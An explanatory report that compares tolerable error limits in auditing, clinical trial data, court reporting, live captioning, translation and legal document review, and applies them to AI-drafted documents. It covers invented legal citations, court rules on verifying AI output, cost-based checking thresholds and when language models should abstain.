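*Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* (Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham, 2008) describes how a research network on drug abuse treatment set its limit on data errors. The clinics asked for a limit at first, but the researchers refused because they had no evidence to base one on. They first audited 24 sites in four trials and found an average of 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields. They then adopted a "relatively arbitrary" limit of 50 per 10,000, which the sites could meet. A site that exceeds the limit gets a second audit. The researchers correct every error they find, and if an error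 has a systematic cause, they search the rest of the database for similar ones.

The usual limit of 50 errors per 10,000 was meant only for copying data from a trial's paper forms into its database. Published error rates for that step average 14 per 10,000, according to Nahm and colleagues. When auditors compare the database with the original medical records, the average is 976. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, which combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.14% when two people typed in the same form independently, 0.29% when one person did, and 6.57% when people extracted the data from medical records.

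Extracting data from medical records is an obvious use for a language model. If a model got 2% of fields wrong, its error rate would be four times the usual limit but less than a third of the rate for people doing the same task. Rejecting the model for exceeding the limit would make little sense if the alternative was a person who exceeded it by more. But the comparison would also have to cover critical fields separately, since a model with fewer errors overall could still make more errors in those fields.

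### Words in a courtroom transcript

Court reporters have to pass speed and accuracy tests. To earn the *Certified Realtime Reporter (CRR)* qualification from America's National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), a candidate must transcribe five minutes of testimony at 200 words a minute with 96% accuracy, without editing the result. That allows 40 errors in 1,000 words. The National Verbatim Reporters Association (NVRA), which certifies reporters who repeat the proceedings aloud for speech recognition software, requires 95% accuracy on each of three five-minute passages, at speeds of 180 to 225 words a minute.

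California's licensing test is stricter, but it gives candidates time to correct their work. Candidates record a simulated ten-minute hearing at 200 words a minute and then have two and a half hours to prepare the transcript, according to the Court Reporters Board of California. The transcript must be at least 97.5% accurate, which allows 50 errors in 2,000 words.

These pass marks show that a reporter can keep up with fast speech, not that a court accepts a transcript in which one word in 40 is wrong. On the job, reporters can ask people to repeat themselves, use a recording and proofread the transcript before certifying it. The percentage also doesn't reflect how serious each error is, so a candidate who drops "not" from a witness's denial could still pass easily.

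### Meaning in live captions

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, used a similar percentage for live television captions. From 2012, English-language captions had to match 95% of the words spoken. In 2014, broadcasters reported that this was often impossible for live programmes and that none of them were complying. The regulator suspended the requirement in 2016 while broadcasters, captioning companies and groups representing deaf and hard-of-hearing people tested an alternative. The CRTC (2019) then replaced it with a minimum score of 98 under the NER model, which measures loss of meaning.

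The score is

(captioned words − error points) / captioned words × 100

and the points depend on how an error affects the viewer.

| Difference between the caption and the speech | Points |
|---|---|
| Different words with the full meaning | 0 |
| Missing detail | 0.25 |
| Wrong word that the viewer can easily work out | 0.25 |
| Missing main idea | 0.5 |
| Wrong word that the viewer can't work out | 0.5 |
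| Clear but false statement | 1 |

If a presenter says "at this point in time" and the caption reads "now", the old test would count several errors and the new one none. The heaviest penalty is for a false statement that makes sense, because viewers cannot tell it is false. Garbled text gets a lighter penalty because viewers can see that something went wrong. By the same logic, an invented but plausible figure in an AI-written report deserves a heavier penalty than an obviously broken sentence.

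Errors are weighted by severity, so a score of 98 does not mean that 98% of the captions are right. Evaluators score ten minutes of a programme, which contain about 1,500 words at an ordinary speaking speed, and the captions can lose 30 points and still pass. At worst, that means 30 false statements, or one every 20 seconds, but it could also mean 120 small errors that hardly confuse anyone. Evaluators don't weight errors by the importance of the subject, because they can't know what each viewer cares about, so a false statement about an evacuation route loses as many points as one about a celebrity's pet.

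The CRTC chose 98 because other countries already used it. One captioning company argued for 99, but the CRTC saw no compelling reason to depart from the international standard. It also rejected a temporary limit of 97 requested by small television stations, which had said that automatic speech recognition could have difficulty reaching 98.

Enforcement is fairly light. Each broadcaster must test two programmes a month, which it chooses itself, and report the results once a year. A captioning company proposed random selection so that broadcasters couldn't pick their best work, but the CRTC declined because nobody had reported problems with the existing method. The CRTC also dropped a proposal that broadcasters should explain how they would fix each failure. Repeated failures can lead to further requirements.

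### Penalty points in translation

Translation companies also weight errors by severity. The standard scoring model of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) assigns 1 penalty point to a minor error, 5 to a major error and 25 to a critical error. A neutral change, such as a reviewer's preference for another word, adds no points. Evaluators divide the total points by the number of words to get a penalty per word, which they can convert into a score out of 100. A 1,000-word translation with ten minor errors and two major ones has 20 penalty points and scores 98.

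An MQM score of 98 isn't comparable to a caption score of 98, because MQM deducts 25 times as many points for a critical error as for a minor one, whereas caption scoring deducts only four times as many for a false caption as for a missing detail. MQM also has no universal pass mark. The client and the translation company agree on one for each kind of text, which might be 99 for a medicine leaflet and 95 for internal emails. Some clients also reject any translation with a critical error, whatever its total score.

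The weights are conventions too, and nobody has shown that one critical error does as much harm as 25 minor ones.

### Documents left out of a lawsuit

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. Companies may have millions of emails and files, so lawyers often use software to find the relevant ones. The main error is missing a relevant document, which lawyers measure in two ways. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant.

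A poor search can still have a low elusion rate. Suppose a company has a million documents, of which 20,000 are relevant. A search selects 25,000 documents and finds 15,000 of the relevant ones, so recall is 75%. The other 5,000 relevant documents are among the 975,000 discarded, so elusion is 0.5%. If only 6,000 documents were relevant, and the search selected 25,000 documents but found 1,000 of the relevant ones, it would still miss 5,000. Elusion would still be 0.5%, but recall would be only 17%.

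American courts do not demand that a search for documents in a lawsuit find everything. The federal rules require a reasonable inquiry and limit the exchange of documents to what is proportionate to the case. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an early decision approving computer-assisted review, Judge Andrew Peck wrote that the rules "do not require perfection". A 2018 order in a lawsuit about chicken prices, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, treats recall (the share of relevant documents found) of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review. The order doesn't make that range a pass mark, because the importance of the missed documents also matters. Missing 5,000 copies of a newsletter is less serious than missing one email in which managers agree on a price.

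The main reason for accepting omissions is the time it would take to find the remaining relevant documents. In the first example, someone who read all the discarded documents would find one relevant document in every 195. At 50 documents an hour, finding all 5,000 would take 19,500 hours. But the other side can ask for a wider search if a sample of the discarded documents turns up important new evidence.

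### The limits side by side

The table converts a limit into errors per 1,000 items only if the limit counts one kind of item and weights each item equally. Rates for different kinds of items aren't directly comparable, since a wrong word usually matters less than a wrong data field or a missing document.

| Work | What the limit counts | Limit | Errors allowed per 1,000 items | If the work misses the limit |
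|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Money misstated | Often 5% of pre-tax profit, as a first step | No conversion | Company corrects the accounts, or auditor objects publicly |
| Controls on transactions | Transactions in which staff skipped a control | 5% or less, or 10% or more with other tests | 50 or less, or 100 or more | Auditor checks more figures |
| Trial data, all fields | Wrong fields | 50 per 10,000 | 5 | Second audit in one research network |
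| Trial data, critical fields | Wrong fields | 0–10 per 10,000 | 0–1 | Each organisation decides |
| Trial data, other fields | Wrong fields | 20–100 per 10,000 | 2–10 | Each organisation decides |
| NVRA reporting test | Wrong words | 95% accuracy | 50 | Candidate fails |
| NCRA realtime test | Wrong words | 96% accuracy | 40 | Candidate fails |
| California reporting test | Wrong words | 97.5% accuracy | 25 | Candidate fails |
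| Live English captions in Canada | Weighted error points | Score of 98 | No conversion | Regulator may add requirements |
| Pre-recorded television captions in Canada | Any error, including spelling | 100% accuracy as a target | 0 | Regulator may add requirements |
| Translation under MQM | Weighted error points | Agreed with the client | No conversion | Client may ask for a revision |
| Documents in a US lawsuit | Relevant documents missed | Recall of about 70–80%, as a guide | 200–300 | Court may order a wider search |

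Nearly all these limits allow some errors. Rules against invented citations are different because they set no acceptable rate at all.

### When are the limits looser?

A later check can justify a looser limit. The PCAOB explicitly lets auditors tolerate more skipped approvals if they also run other tests. The court reporting tests fit the same pattern, since candidates who can't edit their work need a lower score than those in California who can. Live captions don't fit it, because viewers see them immediately and a correction the next day doesn't help someone who has already acted on the wrong information.

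Redundancy also makes errors easier to tolerate. A false caption doesn't receive the full penalty if a graphic on the screen or a later caption corrects it. In a clinical trial, one patient's wrong blood pressure will barely change an average over 2,000 patients. This protection works only if the errors are random. If software converts every patient's weight from pounds to kilograms incorrectly, adding more patients won't correct the average. AI systems can easily make such errors because they often process every record with the same model and instructions.

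Within a profession, limits are usually stricter for more harmful errors. Clinical trial managers may allow ten times as many errors in ordinary fields as in critical ones, and the National Academies recommend much lower error rates for patients' identities and deaths than for secondary measurements such as white blood cell counts. Canada's limit on caption errors is an exception, because it is the same for emergency news and entertainment. Differences between professions are harder to explain by harm. A missing document could decide a lawsuit worth billions, yet courts may accept a search that misses a quarter of the relevant documents.

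The time available to fix errors explains several of these differences better. Canadian broadcasters must aim for perfect captions on pre-recorded programmes but need only a score of 98 on live ones. They must correct a live programme's captions for a repeat if it airs more than 24 hours later for entertainment, or after at least twice the programme's length for news. The words and viewers may be much the same for the repeat, but the broadcaster has had time to fix the errors.

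### Measured harm or custom?

None of these standards derives its number from measured harm. Auditors come closest in principle, because they define materiality by an error's effect on decisions, but their 5% figure began as a habit. According to SEC staff, American accounting standard-setters considered evidence that a rule of thumb of 5% to 10% of net income was widespread, along with official guidelines of 1% to 10% for various disclosures. They declined to set a general percentage because they thought no formula could replace the judgement of someone who knew all the facts.

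In clinical research, too, the usual numerical limit does not follow from the stated principle. *Measuring Data Quality* cites a definition under which trial data are good enough if they support the same conclusions as error-free data. The limit could therefore differ between trials, depending on their size and on which fields contain errors. The popular limit of 50 per 10,000 does not vary with either. Nahm and colleagues explain that the right number is hard to work out, and that organisations tend to pick arbitrary, low limits partly because they fear that a single error will cast doubt on the rest of the data.

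Random errors make a treatment's effect harder to detect, so a trial needs more patients to have the same chance of finding it. Garza and colleagues conclude that published error rates are high enough to require at least 20% more patients in some trials. A sponsor could compare the cost of those patients with the cost of better checking, and set the error limit at the point where further checking would cost more than it saves. This would leave out other harms, such as failing to notice a dangerous side effect.

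Canada's captioning rules show how a limit can depend on what is achievable. Broadcasters couldn't meet the 95% rule, so the regulator, the CRTC, replaced it with a measure that better reflects what viewers understand. The new measure is probably an improvement, but the CRTC did not establish how many false captions viewers can tolerate.

An error limit based on what people can achieve needs to be reconsidered when AI does the work. If software can produce far fewer errors at the same cost, the old limit is too lenient. If it makes fewer errors overall but more of them are plausible falsehoods, work that meets the old limit could still be worse for the reader.

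### Have the standards changed for AI?

Of the audit, clinical and captioning standards described above, only the Canadian captioning rules have a recent revision that deals with AI. In May 2026, the CRTC (2026) extended its captioning policy to large streaming services. Their new, pre-recorded original programmes must have 100% accurate captions, including descriptions of sounds and speakers as far as possible. The CRTC set no accuracy rate for live programmes or for programmes the services buy from other companies. It consulted until July on the orders that would bring the policy into force.

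The CRTC's policy sets no separate error limit for AI captions. The CRTC expects AI to make captioning large catalogues of old programmes easier, but notes that viewers and accessibility groups consider AI captions worse when no human oversees them. It gave the services five years to caption their whole catalogues, partly because a shorter deadline would have forced them to rely heavily on AI. It plans to review the quality of captions on bought-in programmes as the technology improves.

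The other standards have changed less. *Measuring Data Quality* appeared in a journal in December 2023, but its content dates from a 2008 revision. The FRC updated its materiality standard in September 2025 without adding anything about AI-written accounts. An amendment to the PCAOB's sampling standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, but it concerns a paragraph about mistakes unrelated to sampling and doesn't change the tolerable rates.

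The FRC used an AI tool to convert the official PDF of its standard into a web page. It warns readers that no human has verified the page and that they should not treat it as authoritative. The page includes the phrase "a new financial financial standard", although the repeated word could come from the original. The FRC can accept unchecked text on this page because anyone who needs the exact wording can consult the official version.

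## Why are some errors treated as unacceptable at any rate?

A candidate can get one word in 40 wrong and still pass California's court reporting test. But a judge can fine a lawyer for citing a single invented case, even if the other 29 cases in the brief are real. The standard is strict more because of what an invented source suggests about how someone prepared the document than because of the harm that source does.

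### What one invented source reveals

An invented source in a finished document suggests that nobody looked it up, because anyone who had would have failed to find it. It may also suggest that nobody looked up the other sources.

Suppose that 2% of the citations in AI drafts are invented, that lawyers who check their citations remove 99% of the inventions, and that 5% of lawyers don't check at all. A brief with 30 citations then has a 45% chance of containing an invented case if nobody checked it, and a 0.6% chance if somebody did. Once a judge finds an invented case, the chance that this lawyer didn't check rises from 5% to 80%. The 29 real citations are a poor defence, because most citations in an unchecked draft are real too. (These rates are made up for illustration.)

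An invented source also misleads people who rely on the signature at the end of the document. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known example, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* records that Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel punished them for the original mistake, for failing as gatekeepers, and for defending the cases instead of promptly correcting the record. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

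Invented sources are also quick to catch. If confirming that a case exists takes one minute and reading it takes 20, a lawyer can confirm 30 cases in half an hour but needs ten hours to read them.

Some academic conferences are equally strict. In November 2025 the organisers of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, said they would reject papers with hallucinated references without further review, because they consider such references a breach of its code of ethics. Yet scholars routinely tolerate errors that may mislead readers more. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 8% of quotations in medical articles contain a major error, such as citing a source that doesn't support the claim. The difference makes more sense as a judgement about conduct than about harm, because even a careful author can misread a source, whereas an author who cites a nonexistent paper can't have read it.

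### What a signature certifies

In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association advises lawyers on their ethical duties when using generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and they must verify its output. How much they verify depends on the tool and the task. As Williams (2026) explains in *From Process to Evidence*, they can verify less if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The opinion is guidance, and the states decide on discipline.

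The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) adds Part 161 to the court rules. Part 161 took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers civil and criminal cases. Under its general policy, lawyers and people representing themselves may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it. It also contains a model rule that individual courts can adopt.

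Anyone who signs a court paper in New York already certifies that it contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument. Under the model rule, people who use AI must also review the paper carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they have done both. If the court finds they haven't, it may impose a sanction or take other remedial action.

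The New York Unified Court System's notice to lawyers, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026), gives the impression that the review requirement applies in every court, although the wording comes from the optional model rule. The difference may matter little in practice. The committee behind the proposal, quoted in Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, wrote that existing duties already effectively require people to review a paper before submitting it.

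The model rule doesn't specify sanctions, and courts have reacted to invented cases very differently. In another 2023 case in Charlotin's database, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a plaintiff without a lawyer who had cited two invented cases, and imposed legal fees and costs. An Australian court dismissed an appeal that relied on invented authorities but didn't penalize the man who brought it.

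### Zero tolerance and a zero error rate

A court can treat every invented case as unacceptable even if it expects some to occur. Suppose a law firm files 1,000 briefs a year with 30 citations each, and its AI drafts and lawyers' checks are as reliable as in the earlier example. The drafts contain 600 invented cases. The lawyers check every brief and remove 594 of the invented cases, so six still reach a court.

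Under New York's model rule, the lawyers who signed those briefs would have certified truthfully that they did a review, but falsely that the briefs contained no invented material. The judge could decide whether to sanction them, and could treat them more leniently than a lawyer who did no review.

A zero-tolerance rule determines how people respond when they find a violation, but it doesn't measure how often violations happen. If a firm announces that it has "zero tolerance for hallucinated citations", its clients still don't know whether to expect one invented case a year or 50. A manager who thinks the rule means there are no errors might cancel a second check that the firm needs. Harsh punishment for every violation could also encourage lawyers to hide mistakes. But Castel's decision in *Mata* gives them a reason to admit mistakes quickly, because he put so much weight on what the lawyers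 did after others had questioned the cases.

### What the count of court cases can't show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started his database in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were a real problem. It contained 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. With some exceptions, it includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out invented cases that neither the judge nor the other side noticed.

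The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. If there have been 100,000, the 2,334 known cases are 2.3% of them. If there have been 10 million, they are 0.02%. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which text flagged as AI-generated by detection software rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Use is clearly growing, but detectors make mistakes, and complaints are only one kind of filing.

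The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, but delays in finding cases may explain some of it. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, but only about 700 of those date from that period, assuming the second quarter's cases were spread evenly. The others would be older cases found late, so the figures for recent quarters may still rise.

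*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), compiled by the British barrister Matthew Lee, has the same limits. It covers 100 confirmed or suspected incidents. Lee classifies 64% as involving people or companies without outside lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, and that a case in the collection may not involve AI at all. Lee considers hallucinations a significant problem, while Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Better incident counts alone would not settle that disagreement.

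### Consequences outside the courtroom

Consultants and officials also publish invented sources, but the consequences vary more because there is often no judge and no signed certification. KPMG, for example, withdrew its customer service study after GPTZero and the Financial Times exposed its errors.

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page Deloitte report on its shortage of health workers, for which it had paid nearly $1.6 million. The Independent, a Canadian news outlet, found that the report cited papers that don't exist, some credited to real researchers who had never worked together (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct them and stood by its recommendations. As of late November 2025, no refund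 had been publicly reported. Deloitte's Australian firm, however, had to give Australia's government a partial refund for a report published in July 2025 that also cited papers that don't exist.

The Independent found that Deloitte's report used some of the invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analysis. Replacing such a reference with a real one doesn't repair the analysis unless the real paper has the same results. Deloitte's defence would be reasonable if the report's conclusions were based on other evidence.

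Accenture faced similar allegations in November 2026. GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to the consulting firm, according to Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026). Accenture blamed human error for the faults in one, a report on agriculture, and said it had found no evidence that AI caused them. It said the other two were not official Accenture publications. The immediate consequence was bad publicity. Even if Accenture's explanation is true, it doesn't answer the main complaint, which is that readers can't find the missing sources.

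Invented citations can also weaken a government's legal position. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services required organisations with grants for preventing teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its funding notices supported the idea with seven footnotes. A lawyer for the plaintiffs in *Hennepin County v. HHS* checked the footnotes and found that two of them cited articles that seem to be made up. Three more listed real authors but the wrong journals, which had never published the articles. The real articles they resembled didn't support the department's claims.

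Judge Christopher Cooper repeated these findings in an opinion on 19 August 2026 and called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), which quotes the opinion, explains that the footnotes mattered because three quarters of the programme's money must by law go to approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The department itself had also acknowledged that there were almost no national standards for teaching body literacy. Cooper wrote that the department was entitled to its own policy views but could not impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants. The false citations led a federal judge to rebuke the department publicly, in a case that was still open in September.

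### Can courts require checking without knowing the error rate?

James Bryan Williams, who works at a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo, argues that the state's rules and guidelines rely on evidence that doesn't exist. To decide how much to check, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Legal educators tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known and acceptable error rate. An advisory playbook recommends that legal aid organisations define their own measures of success, including error rates. Yet the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are unavailable.

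Williams says that legal institutions fill this gap with procedure, such as training, written policies, small private trials and human review. His example is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi. A law firm had a written policy that required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams points out that the policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and the task required. The court ordered the lawyer to attend AI training, which Williams regards as more procedure.

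There is a good reply to Williams on invented cases. A lawyer who looks up every cited case doesn't need to know whether the tool invents 1% or 20% of them, and a court doesn't need to know the rate to punish a lawyer who didn't look. *Withers* is weak evidence against this, because the right amount of checking for invented cases is to look up every case cited. Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate software, and that one fabricated citation is a different kind of failure from a 5% miss rate in a document search.

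His criticism applies much better to the ABA's opinion, which, unlike New York's model rule, lets a lawyer check a tool's work less if the tool did well in the past. To do that, the lawyer needs some idea of the tool's error rate, and a small private trial gives only a very rough one. A tool that invented 10% of its citations would still produce 20 real ones in a row about one time in eight.

The reply is also weaker for misstated holdings, where the case is real but the court decided something different. A court can require lawyers to read every case they cite, and can later check the brief against the case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to another state's rules that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". But reading a case takes much longer than confirming that it exists, and two competent lawyers can disagree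 about what a court held. Software doesn't yet solve the problem. Williams cites a 2026 test in which Patty Liu and colleagues inserted errors into the citations of legal briefs. The detector that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Detectors reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content.

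Omissions are the hardest case for the reply, because finding a binding decision that a brief omits means redoing the research. One New York judge has identified this as a major problem in AI-generated filings, which sometimes omit appellate decisions that bind the court. The model rule's certification covers only invented material, so a lawyer could comply with it and still miss the most important case. The general duty of competence also applies, but it doesn't specify how much searching is enough. To decide that sensibly, she needs an estimate of how often her tool misses binding decisions. An extra hour of research might be reasonable if it misses one in one brief out of 200, but she should probably do the research from scratch if it does so in one out of every five.

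## How can a tolerable error rate be worked out for a particular document?

One way to set an error limit is to weigh the cost of further checking against the harm it might prevent, as a lawyer does when considering another hour of research. This requires estimates of both. Safety regulators often start instead from the amount of harm people will tolerate. A third approach is to require AI to do at least as well as a competent professional. These methods can give very different limits for the same document.

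### When is another check worth its cost?

Suppose an item has a probability p of being wrong. A check costs c and finds a share d of errors, and an error that reaches the reader causes a loss of L. The check prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, so it is worthwhile if

p > c / (dL)

If a check costs $2 and finds 80% of errors, and an error causes a loss of $5,000, the break-even error rate is 2 / (0.8 × 5,000), or one in 2,000. Below that rate, the check costs more than it saves.

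The limit depends heavily on severity. This table applies the same $2 check to four possible errors in one sales contract, with invented losses.

| Error | Loss | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt word | $1 | None, because the check never pays |
| Wrong telephone number | $100 | 1 in 40 |
| Wrong unit price | $5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Missing zero in the cap on damages | $500,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

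Each kind of error needs its own limit, because a single limit for the whole contract would be far too strict for spelling or far too loose for the cap on damages. However, one reading can find several kinds of error, so the savings add up. If a clause has a 0.03% chance of a wrong price and a 1.2% chance of a wrong telephone number, checking the price saves $1.20 on average and checking the number saves $0.96. Neither saving justifies a $2 check on its own, but a single $2 reading that covers both is worthwhile because it saves $2.16.

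The cost of checking includes the time a checker spends on false alarms. If false alarms add an average of 50 cents per item, the break-even rate for the unit price rises to one in 1,600.

The break-even rate, which shows whether the next check is worthwhile, is different from the error rate that remains after that check. Suppose 1% of items are wrong and each error would cost $5,000. One check reduces the rate to 0.2%, which is still high enough to justify a second. If the second check is independent of the first, it leaves 0.04%, and a third would cost more than it saves. If the checks are highly dependent, the second finds only 40% of the remaining errors and leaves 0.12%. A third routine check might then find almost nothing, so the organisation should stop there. The tolerable rate therefore depends partly on how good the available checks are.

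The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate. If estimates range from $500 to $50,000, the break-even rate ranges from one in 200 to one in 20,000. An average loss also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. If one error in 1,000 costs $5 million and the others cost nothing, the average is $5,000, but a small firm that couldn't survive the $5 million loss needs a stricter limit than the formula gives.

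### When should an AI system leave an item blank?

An AI system that is unsure of an item can leave it for a person to fill in. If that costs $2 and the person always gets it right, while a wrong entry costs $5,000, the system should fill in the item only if its chance of being wrong is below one in 2,500 (0.04%). C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970, as Jiang (2026) notes in *Answer or Abstain*.

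Most tests of language models encourage the opposite behaviour. They give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. A model with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

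p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t.

| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cost of an error compared with a blank |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 times |
| 75% | 3 | 4 times |
| 90% | 9 | 10 times |
| 99.96% | 2,499 | 2,500 times |

The last column uses Jiang's version of the score, which measures each result against a correct answer. A blank loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − t) points. The first three thresholds are examples from the 2025 paper, which misprints the penalty at 75% as 2. Even the 90% threshold suits only a document in which an error is ten times as harmful as a blank.

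The proposal is a method for testing models and does not set the size of the penalty. According to the 2025 paper, the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and the users. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in an updated version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. Someone responsible for a particular document knows much more about the likely harm than a test designer and can set the penalty accordingly.

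A more cautious model leaves more questions blank. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and left 52% blank for somebody to look up. It made about a third as many errors and gave nearly as many correct answers. At a penalty of 3 per error, both models would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

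Lawyers face the same trade-off. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) explains that a wrong citation can lead to sanctions, whereas an unnecessary review only takes the time to look something up. The study's most cautious model picked the wrong court holding least often, but it declined to choose on about one in four items that had a correct holding. In a brief with 30 such items, a lawyer would have seven or eight extra points to research.

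Leaving an item blank does little harm only if someone can see the gap. Scoring every abstention as zero would reward a model for dropping an uncertain allergy from a clinical note without marking the gap. For documents, a marked gap should score zero, and silently omitting a required item should carry its own penalty.

Models also don't reliably follow a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each would have scored higher by never answering. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed how often they abstained. The wording of the instruction had a much larger effect. At a threshold of 75%, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I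 abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

An organisation can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon asked the models whether their answers were correct, used questions with known answers to convert their replies into probabilities, and kept only answers above the threshold. A 90% threshold kept 4% of the answers, and 89% of those were correct. But when Moon calibrated the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, a 75% threshold gave worse results than leaving every answer blank. An organisation would therefore have to calibrate the threshold on documents like its own, and would need thousands of checked items for a requirement of 99.96%.

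### Who bears the loss?

The break-even formula counts a dollar of loss the same no matter who bears it, but the organisation that pays for a check is often not the one that suffers from an error. If a wrong dose costs a patient $5,000 but costs the clinic only $50 in extra work, a clinic that counts only its own losses will find a $2 check worthwhile only at error rates above 5%. If it also counted the patient's loss, the threshold would be one in 2,000.

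Even a calculation that includes everyone's losses can fail to show who bears them. Suppose 0.1% of a hospital's notes contain a critical error, and half of those errors affect the 2% of patients who speak through an interpreter. Then 2.5% of these patients' notes contain a critical error, compared with about 0.05% of other patients' notes. The hospital could reasonably decide that the total loss is small, even though patients who need an interpreter face a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

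Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a real example in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), its explanation of how it makes decisions. In the late 1990s, the average person's annual risk of dying because of gas was about one in 1.5 million. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks on gas heating and put their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk. HSE took enforcement action against such landlords despite the low average.

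One remedy is to set a maximum risk for each person, whatever the total benefit. Another is to consult those who bear the risk. British government guidance, *Managing risks to the public*, recommends that officials find out what concerns the public as well as analysing costs and benefits.

### Working down from tolerated harm

HSE combines a maximum risk for each person with a comparison of costs and benefits. It first published this approach for nuclear power stations in 1988, and Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, still places it at the heart of its decisions. HSE divides risks into three regions:

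- **Unacceptable:** the activity can't continue, whatever its benefits, unless someone reduces the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. For a risk of death that others impose on members of the public, this region begins at about one in 10,000 per year. For workers, it begins at one in 1,000.
- **Tolerable:** people will live with the risk for the sake of its benefits, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
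- **Broadly acceptable:** the risk is trivial by everyday standards. For death, this means below about one in a million per year.

To turn a tolerated risk into an error limit, one divides it by the number of documents that affect a person each year and by the chance that an error causes the harm:

tolerable rate of critical errors per document = tolerated risk / (documents × chance of harm per error)

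Suppose each of a hospital's patients receives four medication lists a year, each with 20 doses, and one critical error in 1,000 kills the patient. (These numbers are invented.)

| Yearly risk of death for each patient | Lists with a critical error | Doses with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40 | about 1 in 800 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 4,000 | about 1 in 80,000 |

Almost nobody would accept the looser limit, because it would allow more than one death a year if the hospital issues 50,000 lists a year to 12,500 patients. HSE writes that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern usually matters more. In practice, the ALARP requirement mostly determines the tolerable error rate.

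ALARP means that an organisation must keep reducing a risk until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It may therefore have to pay for a reduction that costs more than the benefit is worth. Suppose one list in 200 has a critical error, and that these errors give each patient a yearly risk of death of one in 50,000 and cause an average of one death at the hospital every four years. The hospital values preventing a death at $2 million, and can buy independent checks that each cost $2 per list and find 80% of the remaining errors.

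| Check | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Each patient's risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
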